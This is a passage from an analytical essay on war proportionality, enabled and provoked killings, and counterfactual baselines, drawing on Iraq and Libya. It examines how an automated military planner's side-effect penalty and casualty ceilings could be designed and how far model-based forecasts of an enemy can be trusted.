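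Going to war can also be disproportionate because of the soldiers the enemy is expected to kill in response. McMahan argues that a government may not order its soldiers to fight if more of them would die than the cause justifies, even though the enemy would do the killing. The same number of deaths wouldn't rule out the war if the soldiers had freely chosen to fight it. Civilians in the province haven't volunteered to suffer reprisals, so that exception wouldn't cover them.

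As a partial answer to moral blackmail, McMahan suggests counting the deterrence of future threats as a benefit of resisting. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and a planner could use it to excuse almost any death toll.

### When the army is also the police

Saba Bazargan-Forward (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, argues that no single discount for enabled harms is right for every war. He defines enabled harms as those the enemy will commit, against our will, if we fight, and would not commit otherwise. He is sympathetic to discounting them in general, but holds that they should not be discounted when the side that enables the harm has a special obligation to prevent it.

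The police have such an obligation. He imagines a police force that could stop a prolific serial killer by arming and releasing a less prolific one. This would save lives, but he thinks no police force may do it, because its job is to prevent murders and it would be helping to cause them. An occupying army has a similar obligation, because it is the authority in the territory it controls. The obligation is no weaker if the occupation is illegitimate. Otherwise a tyrant could excuse neglecting his people by saying he had no right to rule them.

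His main case is a superpower that invades a dictatorship to stop ethnic cleansing. The invasion itself kills few civilians, but insurgents then murder large numbers of them to deter cooperation with the occupiers. Suppose the ethnic cleansing would have killed 50,000 people, the invaders kill 5,000 and the insurgents kill 20,000. Using the formula w · C − P, from McMahan's account of the harms a war causes and prevents, with w set at 3:

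- Insurgent killings at half weight: 3 × (5,000 + 10,000) − 50,000 = −5,000
- Insurgent killings at full weight: 3 × (5,000 + 20,000) − 50,000 = +25,000

The invasion passes a rule that forbids any positive penalty only if the discount applies. If the superpower had only bombed from the air, and criminals had killed 20,000 people after the local police collapsed, the discount would still apply under Bazargan-Forward because nobody was occupying the country. The two wars could have the same death toll and get opposite verdicts. A planner following this criterion would therefore have a reason to destroy a government without replacing it.

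He also considers an occupier that is doing everything it can to stop the murders. He argues that the occupier knowingly took on a duty it couldn't fulfill, and that it could still prevent the murders by withdrawing. The second point is weak in his own example, because withdrawing would let the insurgents restore the dictatorship and resume the ethnic cleansing.

Suppose 300 of the 900 reprisals in the province happen in towns the army has already freed, and 600 happen behind enemy lines. If the army is responsible only for territory it controls, the charge is 2,500 + 300 + 300 = 3,100. But if the province belongs to the planner's own country, its government arguably has a duty to protect all the inhabitants, including those it can't reach. All 900 would then count in full, and the charge would be 3,400.

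### Four rules and two plans

An alternative plan that relies on ambushes instead of shelling shows what each rule encourages. Under this plan, the planner's own fire kills 2,000 people, while the enemy kills 1,700 in reprisals and another 600 whom it would kill under either plan. The total is 4,300 deaths above the pre-war level, compared with 4,000 for the original campaign.

| What the planner pays for | Original campaign | Ambush plan | Plan with the lower charge |
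|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,000 | 4,300 | Original |
| Own fire only | 2,500 | 2,000 | Ambush |
| Own fire and provoked killings | 3,400 | 3,700 | Original |
| Own fire, with provoked killings at half weight | 2,950 | 2,850 | Ambush |

Charging the planner for all harm leads to the right choice here, but it also rewards the curfew. Charging it only for harm from its own fire gives it no reason to avoid reprisals, however many there are. Bazargan-Forward points out that this also distorts the necessity test. If an army could save ten people either by killing one bystander or by enabling a million deaths, it would have to enable the million deaths, because none of them would count. If provoked killings count at half weight, the planner accepts up to two of them to avoid one death from its own fire.

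Charging the planner in full for both its own fire and the killings it provokes seems the best of the four options for choosing between plans. But it leaves the planner open to blackmail and gives it a reason to claim that the enemy would have killed the victims anyway. It also gives the planner no incentive to evacuate a village that the enemy is about to massacre for unrelated reasons.

None of the four charges includes the 5,400 killings that the campaign prevents, which also depend on the enemy's choices. Let v be the weight on anything the enemy does, including killings it would have committed if the army had stopped. The penalty against stopping is then

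2,500 + 900v − 5,400v = 2,500 − 4,500v

With v = 1 this is −2,000, the plain signed penalty. With v = ½ it is +250, so the campaign scores worse than stopping. The two are equal when v is 5/9. A designer who consistently discounts harm the enemy chooses to inflict can therefore make defense harder to justify, because defense mostly helps by preventing that harm.

If the discount applies only to provoked killings, the penalty is 2,950 − 5,400 = −2,450, which makes the campaign look better than the plain count does. Hurka allows a similar asymmetry. He thinks preventing future wars counts in a war's favor even if it depends on other people deciding not to fight, while harms that depend on other people's decisions may count for less. Anyone who builds this asymmetry into a penalty should say so, since it favors fighting.

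### Telling a provoked killing from any other

Charging for provoked killings requires estimating how many the enemy would have committed without the provocation. McMahan makes this point about Afghanistan. The Taliban began killing civilians as a side effect of combat only after the American invasion, but by 2011 they would have gone on fighting if the Americans had left. He therefore asks how many more civilians the Taliban would kill if the United States kept fighting than if it withdrew, rather than how many they had killed since the invasion.

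Warnings and orders provide some evidence. Bazargan-Forward recounts that before the bombing of Serbia in 1999, the NATO commander Wesley Clark told the American secretary of state that Serb forces would almost certainly attack civilians in response. The warning shows that NATO foresaw the attacks, but it does not show how many the Serb forces would have carried out without the bombing. An order that told a garrison to shoot ten hostages for every soldier it lost would be much more specific.

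Investigators could also compare raided and unraided towns. Suppose the planner raids 30 of the province's 60 towns, and the enemy kills 40 civilians in each raided town and ten in each of the others, for a total of 1,500. If the two groups of towns were otherwise alike, the raids provoked 30 extra killings in each raided town, or 900 in all. But the planner may have raided the towns with the most brutal garrisons. If those garrisons would have killed 25 people each without the raids, the raids provoked only 450 killings, and the full-weight charge falls from 3,400 to 2,950. Wrongly assuming that the towns were alike therefore changes the charge by as much as counting reprisals at half weight.

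The comparison is also wrong if raids in one town change what the enemy does in another. When a garrison sends its execution squad to a raided town, killings may fall in the town the squad left, which makes the estimate of how many killings the raids provoked too high. If the enemy responds by terrorizing every town, the towns that weren't raided no longer show what would have happened without any raids, and the estimate is too low.

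Comparing periods has similar problems. McMahan uses a before-and-after test, which he admits is imperfect, to check whether the Afghan war was responsible for high mortality among children under five. The rate had barely changed, which counts against blaming the war. But he notes that Taliban rule might have kept the rate high before the invasion and the war might have kept it high afterward.

Even a reliable estimate of how many killings were provoked doesn't identify which ones were, and the number depends on how long investigators keep counting. If a garrison reacts to a raid in May by shooting prisoners it would otherwise have shot in August, investigators who stop counting in June will classify all those deaths as provoked, while those who continue to the end of the year will classify none that way.

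## How well the alternative to a war can be estimated

An army can estimate how many killings its raids provoked by comparing one town with another, but it has no second province to show what would have happened if it had stopped fighting altogether. The planner's campaign has a penalty of −2,000 relative to stopping because the forecasts are 14,000 deaths with the campaign and 16,000 without it. If the true figure for stopping is more than an eighth below its forecast, the penalty should be positive.

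Errors matter less when both forecasts share them. Suppose each forecast has a standard error of 2,000 deaths, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The standard error of the difference is

2,000 × √(2 − 2ρ)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and normally distributed, the standard error of the difference is about 2,800, and the campaign has roughly a 76 percent chance of being less deadly than stopping. With ρ = 0.8, the standard error falls to about 1,265 and the chance rises to 94 percent. Overestimating the province's population makes both forecasts too high, so much of the error cancels. But if the designer misjudges how the enemy would respond to a halt, the error doesn't cancel, because it affects only the forecast for stopping.

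### Iraq: invasion or containment

In March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared the cost of the war with the cost of continuing to contain Saddam Hussein's regime. They estimated the cost of the war at $125 billion, which they considered conservative, and the cost of containment at $258 billion to $380 billion.

Containment goes on for years, so they had to assume how long it would last. They gave the regime a 3 percent chance of turning benign in any future year and used a real interest rate of 2 percent. If containment costs c a year, the interest rate is r and the yearly chance that it becomes unnecessary is q, its total cost in today's money is roughly c / (r + q). With their higher estimate of $19 billion a year, that gives

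19 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 380

The value of q is a guess about the politics of a dictatorship. The same containment would cost about $158 billion if q were 10 percent and about $633 billion if it were 1 percent. The 2003 conclusion could still hold despite a large error in q, because containment at $19 billion a year costs more than a $125 billion war unless q exceeds about 13 percent.

The 2003 finding that war would cost less than containment was much less robust to errors in the cost of the war. By 2006 Davis, Murphy and Topel had raised their estimate of that cost to between $410 billion and $630 billion, three to five times the original. Compared with their 2003 range for containment, the war went from saving at least $133 billion to costing at least $30 billion more. In 2002 Nordhaus, in *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq*, had estimated the cost at $100 billion to $1.9 trillion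 over the decade after the fighting, depending on whether the conflict was short or protracted. He also warned that nations have consistently underestimated the cost of their wars.

Even the costs of the war that did happen remained in dispute. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006), in *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, reported that the United States had spent $251 billion on operations by the end of 2005 and that official projections put the total direct cost at around $500 billion. They argued that these figures greatly understated the true cost.

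According to Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), the revised study found that the war might still make sense on a cost-benefit basis, even counting dead Iraqis, once one included the future dangers of an Iraq under Saddam. One assumption was that his rule raised the probability of a major terrorist attack by 4 percentage points in any given year. At the interest rate and q used in 2003, that risk is worth 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 times the cost of one attack. If an attack cost $500 billion, this assumption alone would add $400 billion to the cost of containment, more than the entire 2003 estimate.

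Marginal Revolution very much doubted the 4 points, which makes the invasion look worse. It also thought that Iraq's civil war might have broken out sooner or later anyway, which makes the invasion look better. Three years of war had corrected the estimate of what fighting would cost, but couldn't test either guess about what would have happened without the invasion.

### Libya without NATO

The dispute over Libya is closer to the planner's problem because it is about deaths. NATO intervened there in mid-March 2011, during an uprising against Muammar al-Qaddafi. Alliance officials called the result a model intervention, but Kuperman (2013) called it a model of failure in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?*.

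*Lessons from Libya*, Kuperman's policy brief for the Belfer Center, estimates what would have happened if NATO had not intervened. When it did, Qaddafi had regained control of most of the country and the rebels were retreating toward Egypt. Kuperman therefore assumes that the war was about to end, barely six weeks after it began, with about 1,000 dead. NATO's help let the rebels resume their attack. The war went on for another seven months and killed at least 7,000 more people, and Kuperman attributes all of those deaths to the intervention.

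The comparison also assumes that Qaddafi's forces wouldn't have massacred people in Benghazi, the last rebel stronghold. Kuperman points out that they had retaken five other towns and much of a sixth, Misurata, without a bloodbath. Of 949 people wounded in Misurata in the first seven weeks, only 30 were women or children, which he takes as evidence that the government was aiming at fighters.

The National Interest's *Don't Blame NATO for Libya* argues that Kuperman's result depends on the most optimistic counterfactual available. Qaddafi had promised to spare the rebels, but he had also promised to hunt them from house to house. Kuperman acknowledged that reprisals were possible but dismissed the risk because none had followed earlier rebellions. The article responds that 2011 differed from those rebellions, as Benghazi did from the other towns.

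Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, gives a rough estimate of a 1 in 8 chance of a massacre in the next town after six towns without one. At those odds, a massacre in Benghazi would have had to kill 56,000 people for its expected toll to reach 7,000. So if Benghazi was like the other towns, Kuperman's conclusion is fairly safe. But if Benghazi was a special case as the rebel capital, the six towns are poor evidence about it, and at even odds a massacre of 14,000 would bring the expected toll to 7,000.

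The war might also have continued without NATO. Cato Institute's *No, Libya Intervention Wasn't Humanitarian Success* agrees with Kuperman that a government victory was the most likely outcome, but acknowledges that the rebels might have held on. In that case, it argues, deaths would probably have continued at roughly their 2011 pace, about a fifth of Syria's annual toll, and there was little reason for the war to grow to Syria's scale. The table sets that pace at Kuperman's 7,000 deaths per seven months. These are rough calculations, not published estimates.

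| Libya without NATO | Further deaths in seven months | Signed penalty of the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The government wins at once | 0 | +7,000 |
| The war continues at its 2011 pace | 7,000 | 0 |
| The war reaches Syria's pace | 35,000 | −28,000 |

Defenders of the intervention use counterfactuals too. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong* considers what Libya would look like if NATO had stayed out, and objects that critics never explain how anyone could have protected civilians while Qaddafi was waging war on them. This objection is weaker against Kuperman, who thinks the war was nearly over when NATO intervened.

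*Who Lost Libya* objects that Kuperman's argument relies on hindsight. At the time, diplomats, intelligence agencies, journalists and eyewitnesses were all reporting arbitrary arrests, torture and killings. An estimate of what would have happened can properly use hindsight, but a planner has to decide without it. Kuperman says that early press accounts claimed more than 2,000 deaths in Benghazi alone, while Human Rights Watch later documented 233 in the whole country over the same days. A planner that relied on the press accounts would have started its forecast with a death toll roughly ten times too high.

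Kuperman adds that the prospect of foreign help can lead rebels to provoke a government into retaliating. A baseline without the intervention therefore has to specify whether the rebels still expected help, since they may keep fighting if they did.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

Political scientists have proposed rules for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. Levy wants the starting point to differ from the real world as little as possible, which he calls the minimal-rewrite rule. A few different ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, so asking whether he would have invaded Iraq starts from a small change to history. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 breaks the rule because whatever had made it democratic would also have changed much else, so nobody could tell whether democracy was what prevented the Cold War. Levy also treats an option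 that leaders nearly chose as a smaller change than one they rejected because of its drawbacks.

By this standard the human staff's plan, with 15,000 deaths, is the most credible baseline for the province, because it requires only that the army not use the machine. A halt would require a government under invasion to do something it may never have seriously considered, and it might also require a different cabinet. A repeat of the pre-war year would require that the enemy had never invaded.

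Levy also prefers short forecasts, because the probability of reaching an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. If a forecast has a 90 percent chance of staying right each month, it has a 73 percent chance of still being right after three months and 28 percent after twelve. Shortening the province's twelve-month count to three would make the forecast more reliable, but it would leave out cholera and mines.

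Some quantities are easier to project over years. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated Britain's losses in the First World War by age. Winter used life-insurance records from the preceding decade to project death rates for 1914–18 without a war, then compared them with the actual rates in each five-year age group. A designer with good records, which the Congo lacked, could estimate the 10,000 deaths of a peaceful year this way. The method wouldn't help with the 16,000, because that figure depends on an enemy's decisions.

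Levy also requires that the theory linking the change to its result has passed tests elsewhere, so that nobody can invent one for the occasion. He concedes that the study of international relations has few well-established laws and mostly offers contested relationships of modest strength. A designer could look for past wars in which an army under attack stopped fighting, and count how often the enemy pushed on. If the rate was 43 percent, as in the province, the designer would need about 26 independent cases for the 95 percent margin of error to exclude 24 percent, the level at which the campaign stops looking better than a halt. Finding 26 comparable cases would be hard. Armies also tend to stop because they are exhausted or close to a deal, so how their enemies responded may be a poor guide to how the enemy would respond here.

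The last rule is to allow for redirecting counterfactuals, as when a halted enemy finds a pretext to resume fighting. Lebow argued that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, Russia's growing power would have forced Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replied that German leaders could have foreseen this too, which would have given them a stronger reason to fight before 1917. He recommended writing out rival counterfactuals and testing them by the same standards. A designer could do this with "the enemy halts" and "the enemy pushes on".

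Lebow finds many of the standards in this literature unrealistic and too restrictive, and thinks factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. Historians infer most motives anyway, and later evidence can test some counterfactuals. John F. Kennedy believed that Nikita Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted Kennedy's resolve. Evidence that emerged decades later suggests that Khrushchev instead overestimated Kennedy's resolve, expected an American invasion of Cuba, and sent the missiles secretly because he feared the American navy would stop them. This supports Lebow's view that such questions are researchable, but the evidence came too late to inform decisions in 1962.

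Forecasters' answers also depend on the wording of the question. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome became impossible. Logically the two questions have the same answer, yet the experts gave chance a substantially larger role when they considered the second. Anyone who asks analysts how likely the enemy is to keep advancing should therefore also ask how likely it is to stop, and check that the two probabilities add up to 100 percent.

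### Machines as forecasters of an enemy

A planner would make these forecasts with computer models, which militaries have used for decades. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research from 2022 showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Engineers can fire a missile and compare its path with the prediction, but nobody can rerun a war to test a campaign model, which combines many sources of data with statistical inference. Commanders still receive these models as an aid to thinking.

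Probasco and colleagues advise extra scrutiny for any system that predicts the future, unless its predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. They compare war with the weather. Weather follows such laws and people measure it closely, but forecasters can predict it reliably only a week or so ahead. They also point out that some uncertainty never goes away. Someone who tosses a fair coin often enough will learn that it lands heads half the time, but still won't know how the next toss will land.

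The baseline for a side-effect penalty can be an average over possible outcomes, so the designer needs only the probability that the enemy would push on if the army stopped fighting. But this army can stop fighting this enemy for the first time only once, so the designer can't estimate that probability from repeated trials, as one could with a coin.

More data from the war won't necessarily help either, because machine learning systems tend to fail in settings that differ from those in their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of models for shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A halt by the army would be a similar change. Suppose a model predicts each week whether the enemy will attack, and has been right in 90 percent of weeks over two years. If the army was fighting throughout, that record is little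 evidence of how accurate the model would be in a week when the army has stopped. The record may not even show skill, since a model that always predicted an attack would do as well if the enemy attacked in 90 percent of weeks.

Language models can simulate the enemy as a character that reads reports and issues orders. Probasco and colleagues do not object in principle to using language models in decision support, but say that developers should confine the models to tested tasks. They worry about products meant to do everything from analyzing intelligence to commanding vehicles, through a conversational interface that encourages officers to treat the software as a companion. Playing an enemy commander would need its own validation. The models have improved greatly since 2024, and a better one may infer more from captured orders and old speeches, but it would still lack observations of how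 this enemy behaves when left alone.

Running the simulation many times can make the result look more certain than it is. If a simulated enemy pushes on in 43 percent of 1,000 runs, the standard error is only 1.6 percentage points, but that doesn't measure how closely the simulated enemy matches the real one. Suppose that rewording the briefing, with no change in the province itself, raises the share from 30 to 55 percent. The baseline then rises from 14,650 deaths to 17,275, and the campaign's penalty falls from −650 to −3,275.

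Restraint may be especially hard to simulate. Military histories and wargames are mostly about people who fight, so a model's training data might include few commanders who could have attacked but chose not to. Researchers could test this conjecture on past halts whose outcomes are known. They would have to use cases from after the model's training data ends, or disguise the cases so that the model can't rely on memorized outcomes. They should also score restraint separately. If the enemy held back in 12 of 20 cases, a simulation that always predicts an attack would score 40 percent overall but be wrong in all 12 cases of restraint.

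Human review is a weak safeguard against errors in a simulation. In the Army War College's wargame, an officer defended a plan that was visibly flawed. Errors in a simulated enemy's behavior would be even harder to notice if the behavior seemed plausible.

### Acting on a disputed baseline

Even if nobody can settle which baseline is right, the designer has to decide what the planner may do. One option is to report the penalty under every baseline and let people judge. The table shows these penalties for the province, using the signed measure.

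| Plan | Deaths | Against the pre-war year | Against the staff's plan | Against stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second campaign | 13,000 | +3,000 | −2,000 | −3,000 |
| Original campaign | 14,000 | +4,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |
| Staff's plan | 15,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Stopping | 16,000 | +6,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

The plans rank in the same order in every column, so people need all the columns only when deciding whether a plan is acceptable. A commander who sees +4,000, −1,000 and −2,000 for the original campaign can tell that it is worse than peace and, if the forecasts are right, better than either of the army's alternatives. The last two figures need ranges because both compare the campaign with a forecast.

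Reporting takes time and does not settle the decision. It suits a choice between campaigns, which a government makes a few times in a war. A planner that issues 200 orders a day would produce 600 figures daily, and nobody would read them. A government can also publish only the −2,000 figure.

A stricter option is to judge each plan by the baseline least favorable to it. Under the signed measure, that is always the baseline with the fewest deaths, here the 10,000 of the pre-war year. Suppose the army may carry out only plans whose penalty is zero or less. The original campaign fails because its penalty is +4,000. If the army stops whenever a plan fails, this rule, which is meant to protect civilians, leads to 16,000 deaths instead of the campaign's 14,000.

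The rule does this because it exempts stopping from its test. Without the exemption, stopping and every other plan in the table would fail, as with the earlier hard limit based on the pre-war year.

A designer can fix much of this by using only baselines that someone could bring about. The least favorable baseline is then the staff's plan, with 15,000 deaths. Both campaigns pass, and a plan with 15,500 deaths fails even though it would cause fewer deaths than stopping. Blocking that plan causes no extra deaths as long as the army can really use the staff's plan instead. Someone still has to settle the list of baselines in advance, because each added baseline can only make the rule stricter, and an opponent of the war could keep adding optimistic ones.

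Caution about the enemy's response can also support either fighting or stopping. The campaign leads to 14,000 deaths, while stopping leads to 11,500 if the enemy halts and 22,000 if it pushes on. The baseline least favorable to the campaign assumes that the enemy halts, so the campaign scores +2,500 and fails. But a designer who wanted to avoid the worst possible outcome would fight, because 14,000 deaths are fewer than 22,000. Minimizing the largest possible mistake also favors fighting, which would lead to at most 2,500 more deaths than stopping and could prevent 8,000. A designer told to "assume the worst" therefore needs to know whether that means the worst baseline for the campaign, the worst outcome or the largest mistake.

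The third option is to drop the comparison and have people set a ceiling on absolute harm. A ceiling on all deaths in the province would count the enemy's killings and any epidemic, so a ceiling on deaths from the army's own fire is more practical. If the government sets it at 3,000 for the year, the original campaign, whose fire kills 2,500 people, is within the limit. Investigators can check the count during the war without estimating how a different war would have gone, and the enemy can't change the limit by making promises.

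Such a ceiling does not depend on how many people would die if the campaign stopped. At 2,400 deaths, it would block the original campaign whether stopping led to 11,500 deaths or 22,000. It also does not count reprisals, so the ambush plan would pass easily despite provoking 1,700 killings on top of the 2,000 deaths from the army's fire. Below the ceiling, the planner would have no reason to reduce harm further unless it also kept a penalty for ranking plans. An inflated count, like those in early reports from Benghazi, could stop a campaign that was well below the ceiling.

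The people who set the ceiling will have their own views about what would happen without the war, so the counterfactual influences the ceiling too. They can at least state those views before the planner has proposed anything. The harder decision comes when the army has nearly reached the ceiling and its commanders ask for a higher one. If the people who set the ceiling raise it because of a new forecast from the planner, the army is again relying on the estimate that the ceiling was meant to replace.
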